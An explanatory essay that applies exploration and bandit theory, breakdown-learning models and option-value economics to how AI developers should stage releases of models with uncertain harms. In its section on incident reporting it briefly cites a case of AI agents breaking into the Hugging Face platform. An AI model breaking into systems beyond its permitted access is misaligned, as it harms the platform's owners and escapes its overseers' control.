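# Releasing AI models with uncertain harms as an exploration problem

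## Release decisions and exploration: the basic ideas

A company tests a new AI model before letting outsiders use it, but laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that millions of people will ask of the model or do with its answers. A model may therefore pass its tests while its harms in wide use are still uncertain. The developer then has to choose who gets it (its own staff, a few hundred trusted customers, every subscriber), which abilities to switch on, such as browsing the web or running code, and how soon to widen access. Each choice affects both how much damage the model can do and how much the developer learns, since some harms only appear in use.

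In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover whether to deploy a model, but not how to release one that clears the threshold and still has dangerous uses. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), release decisions are hard because developers are uncertain about the downstream effects and have many release strategies to choose from.

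An older body of mathematics, on exploration, deals with roughly this kind of choice. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from the result, despite some immediate risk or loss. How useful this mathematics is for decisions about releasing AI models depends on how well a release fits its assumptions.

### Exploring and exploiting

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. In each round, the decision-maker picks one option and sees its reward, but not the rewards the others would have given. Slivkins notes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that the original application was the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while minimising harm to the patients. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*,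 Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) describe the difficulty as balancing exploitation, which means staying with the option that has given the best rewards so far, against exploration, which means trying options that might give better rewards later.

A choice between two models is enough to show the problem. Suppose the developer knows from long experience that the existing model completes 60% of the tasks people give it. The developer doesn't know what share the new model completes, so it treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. That starting assignment is a prior, the probability given to a claim before seeing the evidence. The posterior is the probability after seeing it.

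The arithmetic is simple when each outcome is a success or a failure. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) uses the beta distribution, a family of curves fixed by two numbers, *a* and *b*, with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). The "no idea" prior has *a* = *b* = 1, so its mean is 50%. Each success adds one to *a* and each failure adds one to *b*.

The new model looks worse on the prior alone, with an expected success rate of 50% against the old model's 60%. A developer who always takes the option that looks best today will therefore stay with the old model forever and never find out whether the new one completes 90% of tasks. Trying the new model on a single task loses an expected 1/10 of a task. The trial has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the posterior mean rises to 2/3, and switching gains 1/15 of a task on each later one. If it fails, the mean falls to 1/3 and the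 developer goes back to the old model. The trial therefore gains an average of 1/30 of a task on each later task, so it is worth making whenever more than three tasks remain after it.

Thompson sampling is a popular rule for deciding how much to explore. It picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. In a three-option example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), those probabilities are about 82%, 0 and 18%, so the rule almost never picks the second option, which is almost certainly not the best. In the example above, the rule would choose the new model for the first task with probability 40%, the prior chance that its success rate exceeds 60%. This seems fine if a failure means a dull answer, but it would be reckless as a first step with a product that might injure people.

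### Regret

To compare rules for exploring, researchers use regret: the loss compared with having known the best option from the start. If μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μ(aₜ) the average payoff of the option chosen in round *t*, then regret after *T* rounds, in the definition Slivkins gives, is

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Regret includes losses from too much caution as well as from haste. Suppose the old model succeeds on 60% of tasks. If the new model's true success rate is 90%, using the old one for 100 tasks produces a regret of 30 tasks. If the true rate is 30%, using the new one for 100 tasks also produces a regret of 30. Trying that poor model once and then returning to the old one produces a regret of only 0.3.

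The main theorems describe how slowly regret can grow. A simple rule tries every option a set number of times and then commits to the apparent winner, and its regret grows roughly as *T* to the power 2/3. A better rule alternates between options and drops one as soon as the evidence clearly shows it is worse, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 10,000 under the first rule and 1,000 under the second.

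In both cases regret per round shrinks towards zero, which counts as success for most purposes, but total regret keeps growing. This matters little when the losses are missed clicks on a news site, but a thousand injuries are serious even if only one use in a thousand causes one.

### Fitting a release to the model

The parts of a release correspond to the parts of a bandit roughly as follows.

| Part of the problem | In a release |
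|---|---|
| Option | Withhold the model, give it to a small group, give it out with some abilities switched off, give it to everyone |
| Exposure | How much people use the model at a given time, counted in users, conversations or tasks |
| Payoff | Benefits to users and others, minus harms |
| Observation | Whatever reaches the developer: usage logs, complaints, outside researchers' findings, news reports |
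| Stopping | A condition, fixed in advance, for halting, widening or ending the release |

Releasing a model differs from the textbook bandit problem in two ways. In the textbook problem, the learner pulls one arm once per round, whereas a developer also chooses how many pulls to make at once, and a thousand simultaneous conversations can cause harm before anyone has read the first complaint. The textbook learner also observes the payoff of every pull, but a release can cause harm without any record of it reaching the developer.

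However, a developer sometimes learns more than a gambler does. In Slivkins's example of a shop, a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price, so one sale gives the shop information about several prices. Something similar probably holds for a model's abilities. If a model does no damage with web access on, that is decent evidence that it would do none with web access off, but the reverse inference doesn't hold.

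The closest existing work concerns ordinary software. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) treats the phased release of a new feature as a bandit problem that proceeds in batches. At each stage, some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The algorithm updates a prior about the difference between the two, then gives the new version to as many users as it can while keeping the probability of exceeding a preset budget for losses below a chosen limit. If no number of users meets that condition, no one gets the new version and the release halts. The method thus controls exposure, and it raises exposure when it can because launching a good feature slowly delays its benefits. However, it counts only losses to the business, and the basic version assumes that these follow a bell curve. Harms from an AI model may behave quite differently, depending on what the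 developer doesn't know about them.

### Three levels of ignorance

In the mildest case, the kind of harm is known but its rate is not. For example, everyone agrees that a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, but it is unclear how often. Bayesian updating works well here. Suppose a developer assigns a 10% probability to a model being dangerous, meaning that it injures someone once in every 1,000 conversations on average, and a 90% probability to it never injuring anyone. After 1,000 conversations without injury, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 3.9%. After 3,000, it is about 0.5%. A single injury would raise it to 100%. The breakdown model of technology adoption builds on this asymmetry.

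If the model *is* dangerous, it injures three people on average during the 3,000 conversations needed to collect this evidence. The evidence is also much weaker if the dangerous type injures someone only once in a million conversations, because 3,000 conversations without an injury then lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.97%.

The next case is a known harm of unknown severity. A developer may be sure that criminals will use a model to find software flaws, and have a fair idea how often, without knowing how much damage a typical case does or how bad the worst would be. Counting incidents helps less here. If 9,999 incidents in 10,000 cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $100 million, the rare incident accounts for ten times as much of the expected loss as all the others together. Yet there is a 99% chance that the first hundred incidents include no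 such case. An average taken from them would then be far too low, and the developer could not detect the error from the data.

Worst is a kind of harm that nobody has named. Steele and Stefánsson, two philosophers, call this predicament "limited awareness" in *Beyond Uncertainty*: the decision-maker doesn't know which possibilities are relevant, let alone which of them is true. They illustrate it with a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. She never considers that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (In Australia in the 1920s the moth did wipe out the cactus. Some other imported pest controls there turned out badly.)

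Updating can't fix this, because evidence only shifts probability among the possibilities already on the list. But Steele and Stefánsson think people can anticipate becoming aware of *something* new, and can recognise situations where this is more likely, even though they can't predict what it will be. Releasing a new kind of technology seems to be one of those situations. That is a reason for some extra caution, though it doesn't provide a number to put into a formula.

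*Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, draws a related distinction between risk (known outcomes with known probabilities), strict uncertainty (known outcomes with unknown probabilities) and ignorance (only some outcomes known). By these definitions, even the mildest case above is strict uncertainty. A Bayesian treats it as risk by choosing a prior, but reasonable people may choose different priors.

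### Five assumptions

Slivkins lists three assumptions behind the basic bandit problem: the decision-maker observes only the payoff of the chosen option, each option's payoffs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and every payoff lies within set limits. For releases, it is more useful to restate these, along with some the textbook leaves implicit, as five assumptions about harm.

1. The developer sees the harms. In a bandit the payoff appears after every round. A person whom bad advice has hurt may never connect the injury with the advice, or may never report it.
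2. The developer sees them soon, before the next decision. The detection delay is the time between a harm and the moment the decision-maker learns of it. If exposure doubles every week and the delay is a month, the developer is steering by what happened at about a sixteenth of the present scale.
3. The harms are bounded. No single round can cost more than a fixed amount, which is why a few bad rounds disappear into the average.
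4. The harms are stoppable. A gambler who leaves a machine loses nothing more to it. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, or knowledge that they have already gained.
5. The harms are alike at small and large scale. Payoffs from a fixed distribution don't depend on how many other people are playing. Li and colleagues make a version of this assumption in a footnote, where they take it that no user's outcome depends on which version other users receive.

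The theory depends on the third and fourth more than it appears to. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees work by trying essentially everything, which is acceptable only if every mistake is recoverable. They multiply payoffs instead of adding them, where each payoff is the chance of getting through that round without catastrophe. A 99.9% chance of safety per round looks excellent as an average, but over 1,000 rounds it leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster.

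Under this stricter goal, they prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep consulting a mentor who knows what to do or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But they also prove that if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the algorithm needs advice less and less often and its safety record approaches the mentor's. It's easy to imagine a human doctor mentoring an AI doctor, but much less clear who could mentor a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

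### Bandits that already choose models

Bandit algorithms for deploying language models already exist, and they show how the method works when its assumptions hold. Most are routers, programs that decide which of several models should answer a given request. *Keeping Up with the Models* (Li and Li, 2025) presents StageRoute, an algorithm that also chooses which models to deploy. At fixed intervals, StageRoute picks a limited number of models to keep live, including newly arrived ones, and between those points it assigns each query to one of them. It aims for the best answers within a budget. It chooses optimistically, scoring each model on the highest quality and lowest cost that the evidence so far allows, so it treats an untested model as promising until the evidence suggests otherwise. This is sensible when the worst outcome is a wasted query, but it is a poor policy when a model could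 cause an injury.

*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the payoff for a router meant for production use. By default, the payoff is a quality score between 0 and 1, minus 0.4 times the cost and 0.3 times the delay (each scaled from 0 to 1). It also falls by 0.5 if the provider refuses the call for exceeding a usage limit, and by 0.3 if the output has the wrong format. There is no separate term for harm. An operator could add a check for harmful answers to the quality score, but it would cover only the harms somebody had thought to check for.

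Other systems have similar aims. *ParetoBandit* (2026) maximises quality under a ceiling on average cost per request, and *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) names performance and cost as the two competing objectives. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, use bandits to decide which prediction model stays in service and when to roll one back. The risk they acknowledge in exploring on live users is a worse user experience.

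All of these fit the five assumptions fairly well, because quality and cost can be measured soon after each answer, fall within known limits, and stop mattering once the next request goes to another model. A stated guarantee can still be narrower than it sounds. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) credits its router with "safety" in a table comparing it with rival methods. The guarantee is that, with high probability, a set share of responses will satisfy the user, and it requires a fallback model whose satisfaction rate is already known. It doesn't cover harm to other people, since a user may be satisfied with an answer that helps to injure someone else.

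Some routers do screen requests for harm. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested that approach on requests from categories of harm they had left out of training, and found that it reduced harm only slightly compared with using one preselected model for everything.

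## Learning from breakdowns: when to start and when to stop

A router that tries an unproven model risks wasting a query, but when a model might injure people, its developer needs a theory in which the injuries themselves are the evidence. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) develops such a theory, using aircraft batteries as its example. Plane makers wanted to replace nickel-cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones, but didn't know how often the new ones would fail in service. After several suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

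A breakdown, in this sense, is a harmful event that arrives at an unknown rate and is evidence that the technology is dangerous.

### The model

At every moment the developer divides its effort between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option carries a steady loss of *s* a year. For an airline this is the extra fuel needed to carry a heavier battery, and for an AI developer it is the benefit people miss while the model is held back. The risky option is to release the model. If the model is good, it never breaks down (a later part of the theory relaxes this). If it is bad, it breaks down at random, on average λ₁ times a year under full exposure, and each breakdown does an average harm of *h*. At half exposure, breakdowns come half as often and people lose half of *s*.

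The developer knows *s*, *h* and λ₁, but not whether the model is bad. It assigns a probability *p* to the model being bad. It discounts future costs at a rate *r* per year and wants to minimize the expected total cost. A bad model isn't worth releasing, so λ₁*h* is larger than *s*.

While the model is in use and nothing happens, *p* falls. After *t* years of full exposure without a breakdown,

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{-\lambda_1 t}.$$

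Suppose a bad model breaks down once every two years on average, so λ₁ = 0.5. If a developer initially puts the probability *p* that the model is bad at 10%, it falls to 6.3% after one year without a breakdown and 0.9% after five. A single breakdown raises *p* to 100%, and the developer withdraws the model for good. Since this settles when to stop, the hard decision in this version is whether to start.

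### How much risk to accept at the start

Withholding the model forever costs *s* every year, which has a present value of *s*/*r*. Releasing it until the first breakdown costs nothing if it is good. If it is bad, then on the day of the breakdown the developer pays *h* and goes back to losing *s* a year, a total of *h* + *s*/*r*. That day lies at some random point in the future, and discounting for the wait multiplies the total by λ₁/(*r* + λ₁) on average. Releasing is the better choice when

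$$p \cdot \frac{\lambda_1}{r+\lambda_1}\left(h + \frac{s}{r}\right) < \frac{s}{r},$$

which rearranges to a cut-off:

$$p < p^* = \frac{(r+\lambda_1)\,s}{(rh+s)\,\lambda_1}.$$

A developer who ignored learning would compare only the current expected harm, λ₁*hp*, with *s*, and release when *p* is below *s*/(λ₁*h*). This lower cut-off is also the right one for a release that nobody can withdraw, because the expected harm then continues at λ₁*hp* a year forever.

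Take *r* = 0.05, λ₁ = 0.5 and *s* = 1, so that losses are measured in years of the model's benefit, and let the harm from a breakdown be *h* = 100. Withholding the model means a loss of 20 in present value, and releasing it means an expected loss of about 109*p*. The cut-off is then 0.18, against 0.02 without learning. At an 18% probability of danger, the expected harm per year is nine times the benefit, and it stays above the benefit for almost five years without a breakdown. The developer accepts this because the harm ends with the first breakdown, while the benefits of a good model continue indefinitely.

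There is a limit to how much learning can justify. Dividing one cut-off by the other gives

$$\frac{p^*}{s/(\lambda_1 h)} = \left(1+\frac{\lambda_1}{r}\right)\frac{rh}{rh+s} < 1+\frac{\lambda_1}{r}.$$

With these numbers, learning multiplies the tolerable probability by at most 11. (Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, write the cut-off in odds, and in that form the multiplier is exactly 1 + λ₁/*r*.) The multiplier depends on how fast a bad model reveals itself relative to how fast the developer discounts, so it varies a lot between cases:

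| Case | Cut-off without learning | Cut-off with learning |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 100, λ₁ = 0.5, *r* = 0.05 | 2% | 18% |
| Breakdowns ten times as costly (*h* = 1,000) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Breakdowns rare and enormous (*h* = 10,000, λ₁ = 0.005) | 2% | 2.2% |
| A more patient developer (*r* = 0.01) | 2% | 51% |
| A successor replaces the model after about a year (*r* = 1) | 2% | 3% |

The rare and enormous breakdowns do the same average damage per year as those in the top row. But a bad model that causes them runs for 200 years on average before its first breakdown, so people would learn almost nothing in time from watching it. Learning from breakdowns therefore helps very little with the kind of disaster that people worry about most.

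A more patient developer is bolder because it puts more weight on the long stream of benefits that follows if the model turns out to be good. In the bottom row, the chance of replacement counts as extra discounting, which is probably closer to how AI companies work, since few models stay current for long. If what a developer learns from one model carries over to its successors, the effective horizon is longer and the cut-off is higher.

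### All or nothing

In Keller and Rady's model, the best policy is full exposure until the first breakdown if *p* is below the cut-off, and no exposure if *p* is above it. Starting with a small release and expanding it as confidence grows is not optimal in either case.

This is because, at any moment, the expected harm from exposure and the information it yields are both proportional to the amount of exposure. If the first conversation is worth its risk, so is the millionth, and a smaller release delays both the learning and the benefit. Below the cut-off, each day without a breakdown makes the developer more confident, so it has no reason to stop. Above the cut-off, it never releases the model, so it learns nothing and stays as worried as before. Given the same model, a developer who thinks there is an 18% chance that it is dangerous will therefore release it fully, while one who puts the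 chance at 19% will never release it.

The penalty for starting slowly can be small, however. At a 10% probability of danger and *h* = 100, the expected loss is 10.9 for full release from the first day, 11.2 for a year of half exposure followed by full exposure, and 20 for never releasing. The cautious year therefore adds a loss equal to about three months of the model's benefit, so a modest change in the assumptions could make the gradual start better.

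The assumptions are demanding. The result needs four of the five listed earlier: the developer sees every harm, sees it at once, can stop it at once, and faces the same danger per conversation at any scale. It also needs three more:

- The developer learns only through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, let a firm learn by waiting as well, which is one of several reasons to go gradually.
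- The developer knows the rate λ₁ and the average cost *h*, and the size of a breakdown carries no information about whether the model is bad.
- Only the expected cost matters. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 100.

The last two look especially doubtful for a new AI model. A developer who doesn't know whether a bad model would break down weekly or once a century can't calculate *p*\*, and the table shows how much depends on that rate.

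### When one breakdown doesn't settle the matter

Good products also fail occasionally. In Keller and Rady's general version, a good technology breaks down at a rate λ₀ that is above zero but lower than the bad technology's rate, λ₁. Each breakdown then multiplies the odds that the technology is bad by λ₁/λ₀.

Suppose a good model breaks down on average once in 200 years (λ₀ = 0.005) and the other numbers stay the same, with *h* = 100. A breakdown then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 100. A developer who had put the probability of danger at 1 in 2,000 raises it to about 5%, and one who had put it at 1% raises it to 50%. The cut-off for withdrawing the model has no closed formula in this version, but here it lies between 9% and 18%. It is therefore rational for the first developer to keep the model in service and for the second to withdraw it. The first developer then needs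 about nine years without a breakdown to regain its earlier confidence.

The best policy is still to release the model fully on one side of the cut-off and not at all on the other. But the developer may now withdraw a good model after an unlucky breakdown, which cannot happen in the simpler version. After the withdrawal, no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake.

### Several developers

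Airbus changed its plans because of fires on Boeing's aircraft. Keller and Rady mainly study this kind of situation, where several players face the same unknown danger and each sees how much the others use the technology and what happens to them. They assume that the players' technologies are either all good or all bad. For AI, this assumption might roughly fit a danger from an ability that all the leading models share, but not one from a fault in a single company's training.

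If *N* developers act jointly and good models never break down, their cut-off is

$$p^*_N = \frac{(r+N\lambda_1)\,s}{(rh+Ns)\,\lambda_1}.$$

With *h* = 100, this is 0.18 for one developer, 0.30 for two and 0.67 for ten. Every developer learns from a single breakdown, so the group suffers one accident and all its members get the answer sooner. This assumes that news of a breakdown spreads instantly. Ten companies at full exposure will stop at the first breakdown only if they all hear of it before the second.

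Developers who act separately release less than they would if they acted together. Each would like the others to take the risk, since it can learn by watching what happens to them. With two developers and the numbers above, both release fully when *p* is below 0.0375. Between 0.0375 and about 0.21 both hold back somewhat, and above 0.21 neither releases.

In the middle range, at a 10% probability of danger for example, a lone developer would release fully, and so would two acting jointly. But two acting separately each choose only about 15% of full exposure, so together they test less than a third as much as one would alone. If nothing breaks, they widen their releases step by step and reach full exposure after about three years. They release gradually because each is waiting for the other, though from outside this would look like a careful staged release.

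The presence of other developers also encourages some testing. Two separate developers start experimenting at probabilities up to about 0.21, while a lone developer would stop at 0.18. When one developer tests without an accident, its rival becomes more confident and tests more, and the first developer learns from those tests. Keller and Rady find this encouragement for any number of developers, but free-riding still keeps testing below the level that would be best for them jointly.

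Letting others go first doesn't always benefit a developer, either. Keller and Rady construct cases in which two developers take turns. One goes first while the danger still looks high, and if nothing breaks, the other takes over and the first stops. The developer that sat out the most dangerous period can end up worse off, because its own turn cancels whatever it gained from watching.

Developers in the middle range can be worse off with a little more free evidence. If a laboratory test would move the two developers in the earlier example from 10% to either 5% or 15%, with equal chances, the expected cost to each rises from 8.1 to 8.4. Each loses more from the other's change in behaviour than it gains from the information. A sufficiently informative test would still help both.

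### When nobody sees who is testing

Bonatti and Hörner change one assumption, so that everyone still sees the breakdowns but no one sees how much their rivals are using the technology. A year without breakdowns could then mean either that the technology is safe or that the rivals have not started using it.

In the only symmetric equilibrium (which, with two developers, is the only equilibrium), each developer picks its starting date at random and goes to full exposure on that date. The date has to be unpredictable because a developer would wait and watch if it knew the other would start soon, and would begin immediately if it knew the other would start late. At a 10% probability of danger, with the same numbers as before, a developer on its own would start at once. With two developers, each has only about a 10% probability of starting on the first day, and about an 18% probability of waiting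 almost ten years, provided nothing breaks in the meantime.

A developer that started early is also more optimistic than one that is still watching, even though both have seen the same public record, because the early starter knows that at least its own use has gone well.

These are the expected costs to each developer at a 10% probability of danger, in years of the model's benefit:

| Arrangement | Expected cost |
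|---|---|
| Nobody releases | 20 |
| One developer alone | 10.9 |
| Two, who see each other's breakdowns only | 10.0 |
| Two, who also see each other's exposure | 8.1 |
| Two acting jointly | 6.7 |

Most of the gain from having a second developer disappears when exposure is hidden. Adding more developers doesn't restore it, since Bonatti and Hörner show that this slows learning and lowers nobody's costs when exposure is hidden. This suggests that a register of accidents is much more useful if it also records how much use each company's model has had. Bonatti and Hörner also find that mutual insurance, in which the others partly compensate whoever suffers a breakdown, restores the joint optimum whether or not exposure is visible.

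Free-riding can be expensive in practice. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* uses drilling records to estimate how long companies wait to learn from competitors' wells. Removing the incentive to free-ride would raise the industry's surplus by 52%, and a perfect flow of information would raise it by 24%. But oil companies are mostly waiting for good news, so these numbers don't transfer to accidents.

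### Do AI developers fit the picture?

Learning from breakdowns assumes that they are public, which is doubtful for AI. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, current rules don't reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. In one of its examples, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This may change, as *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for it.

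*Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) models people who choose when to adopt a new technology, cannot reverse that choice, and are tempted to wait for others' results. The best policy in the model is to publish bad news immediately and withhold good news until a fixed date. This is because bad news stops people from making a mistake, while the prospect of good news mainly gives them a reason to wait, which slows down the evidence for everyone.

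All this theory assumes that developers compete only over who tests first, and that each bears all the harm from its own breakdowns. If developers bear only part of the harm, the problem can reverse. With *h* = 100, a lone developer who bears a tenth of the harm would release at any probability of danger below 73%, compared with 18% if it bore all of it.

Competition for profit can have the same effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Progress by the more advanced firm raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, and the firms know how large it is, so this isn't a model of learning from use. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point, though it can be further than a monopolist would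 go. When each finds out slowly enough, in some outcomes neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did too. If companies were mainly free-riding on each other's tests, they would instead complain that their rivals weren't releasing enough. So for the leading AI companies, the pressure to keep up is probably stronger than the temptation to wait and watch.

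## Why release gradually at all

In the breakdown model, a lone developer releases either fully or not at all. Most people would expect a careful developer to start with a few users instead, and that can be the better policy if part of the release is irreversible, if news of harm arrives late, or if the developer can learn something by waiting. But some of these conditions favour holding the model back completely for a while.

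### Option value

The argument from irreversibility began with decisions about whether to develop wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that nobody can restore after development and whose value in the wild state is uncertain. They showed that preservation deserves extra credit if better information about that value may arrive later, because preserved land can still be developed then. This holds even if the decision-maker cares only about average outcomes. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year, and economists now call the extra credit option value.

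Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, which anyone can then copy and keep. Publishing is worth 10 if the model is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and the developer puts the probability of danger at 20%. The expected value is +2, so publishing today is better than never publishing. But if a year of laboratory tests would show whether the model is safe, and the delay would reduce the value of publishing a safe model from 10 to 9, the developer can wait and publish only if the model is safe. Waiting has an expected value of 7.2, and the difference of 5.2 is the option value of waiting.

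This result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices. It can fail when people choose how much to develop, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised. One exception is when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

Option value is an argument for waiting, which isn't the same as releasing gradually. The argument also holds only if tests during the wait produce information. Otherwise, a developer that waits a year gives up that year's benefits and gains nothing.

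### When only use teaches

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies learning by doing in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He assumes that evidence of harm comes only from use, so waiting provides no evidence.

The model has two periods. In each one a planner chooses the exposure *x*, from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. The technology is harmful with prior probability μ, in which case full use also does damage *d* > *b*. The planner discounts second-period payoffs by a factor δ < 1. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability *x*₁, the first-period exposure. After full use in the first period, the planner therefore knows for certain whether the technology is harmful.

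Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology. The expected payoff is

$$V(x_1) = x_1(b-\mu d) + \delta \max\{0,\; b-\mu d+\mu x_1(d-b)\}.$$

The first term is the expected net benefit in the first period. In the second, μ*x*₁ is the chance of discovering a harmful technology, and *d* − *b* is the loss that withdrawing it then avoids. As *x*₁ rises, the payoff follows a straight line, or two straight lines that bend upwards where they meet, so the best choice is always 0 or 1. This is the all-or-nothing result again. Full release is worth *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*, which is at least zero when

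$$\mu \le \frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}.$$

(The January 2024 draft prints *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoffs.)

If *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and δ = 0.9, a planner who cannot learn would release when μ is below *b*/*d*, or 20%. With learning, the limit rises to 32%. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 25% expects to lose 0.25 in the first period, but has a 75% chance of learning that the technology is safe and then gaining 0.9. As in the breakdown model, learning can justify full release even when the planner expects the technology to do more harm than good today.

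Now suppose the planner can't withdraw anything, so second-period exposure can't be lower than *x*₁. If the technology turns out to be harmful, the planner can only decline to add more. For an optimist, with μ below *b*/*d*, the payoff becomes

$$V(x_1) = (x_1+\delta)(b-\mu d)+\delta\mu(d-b)\,x_1(1-x_1).$$

The product *x*₁(1 − *x*₁) is what makes a partial release worthwhile. A larger first release is more likely to reveal the harm, but it leaves less of the world to protect from it. At zero exposure the planner learns nothing, and at full exposure the planner learns everything too late. The best first-period exposure is

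$$x_1^* = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{b-\mu d}{2\mu\delta(d-b)},$$

capped at 1. (The draft misprints this formula too.) At μ = 20% it is exactly one half. There is then a 10% chance that the technology is harmful and the planner finds out in time to spare the other half of the world. That saves 2 units of net damage in the second period, so the half-release is worth 0.18. Full release and no release are both worth nothing.

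| Prior probability of harm | Best first-period exposure, no learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 20% | Any amount | 100% | 50% |
| 22% | 0 | 100% | 44% |
| 25% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the irreversible case, a mildly pessimistic planner should still release the model to some extent, with the best level of exposure falling to about 41% at a prior of 23%. If the planner is any more pessimistic, the best level drops straight to zero. A tiny trial wouldn't help then, because a clean result would be too weak to justify expanding the release.

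Being able to withdraw a model makes releasing it much more valuable. At a 20% prior, the best reversible release is worth 0.72, four times as much as the best irreversible one. Even partial reversibility makes the best first release much larger. If the planner could recall a quarter of the early exposure, the best first release at that prior would rise from 50% to 67%. If the planner could recall half, it would rise to 100%.

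The version Gans published in 2025 keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, more strongly when adoption is reversible. His newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), is more cautious, recommending small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage and reforms that make adoption easier to reverse. The model supports small experiments only when adoption is irreversible, and even then "small" means roughly half.

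### When waiting teaches

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume the opposite about learning. In their model, a new technology may lead to a disaster, which would arrive at a random date that doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore evidence that none will come, even if nobody has adopted the technology. They say they assume this mainly for simplicity, but they also think people can recognise many misuses of a new technology before it is widely used.

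The economy consists of many sectors, such as education or banking. The old technology produces output *Q*_O per sector, growing at a rate *g*_O, and the new one produces *Q*_N, growing faster, at *g*_N. When a disaster strikes, each sector that uses the new technology suffers damage equal to *k* times its output, and *k* is larger in some sectors than in others. With probability η a sector finds that it can't switch back. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ its yearly arrival rate and *r* the discount rate, a sector should adopt once

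$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{(k-1)\,Q_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

This version assumes that both technologies suit every sector equally well. The left side is the extra output from adopting today. The right side is the chance per year that a disaster traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on. If no disaster occurs, μ falls over time and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so every sector eventually adopts it.

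Each sector, however, switches completely on its own date, and adoption across the economy is gradual only because the damages differ between sectors. If *k* were the same everywhere, all the sectors would switch on the same day. For a developer, this suggests widening a release use by use, from the least dangerous to the most dangerous, instead of giving a growing number of people access to every use from the start.

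Their numerical example assumes a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, in which case it arrives after 20 years on average. It also assumes a 50% chance of being trapped and damages between one and five times a sector's output. When the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, although by the formula it starts sooner, with the first sectors adopting after about 9 years instead of 18. The damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so a trapped sector loses more every year. Dividing the yearly loss by *r* − *g*_N gives its present value, and with a discount rate of 4%, the faster growth makes that value seven times as large. Waiting a few more years sacrifices little by comparison, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

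The effect is this strong partly because 3.8% is close to the discount rate. It also depends on damage growing as fast as ability. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman hold damages fixed and find that faster growth then calls for faster adoption. The same reversal occurs in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. They argue that many feared harms of generative AI grow with its abilities. This seems right for disinformation or cyberattacks, but less clear for harms such as cheating in exams.

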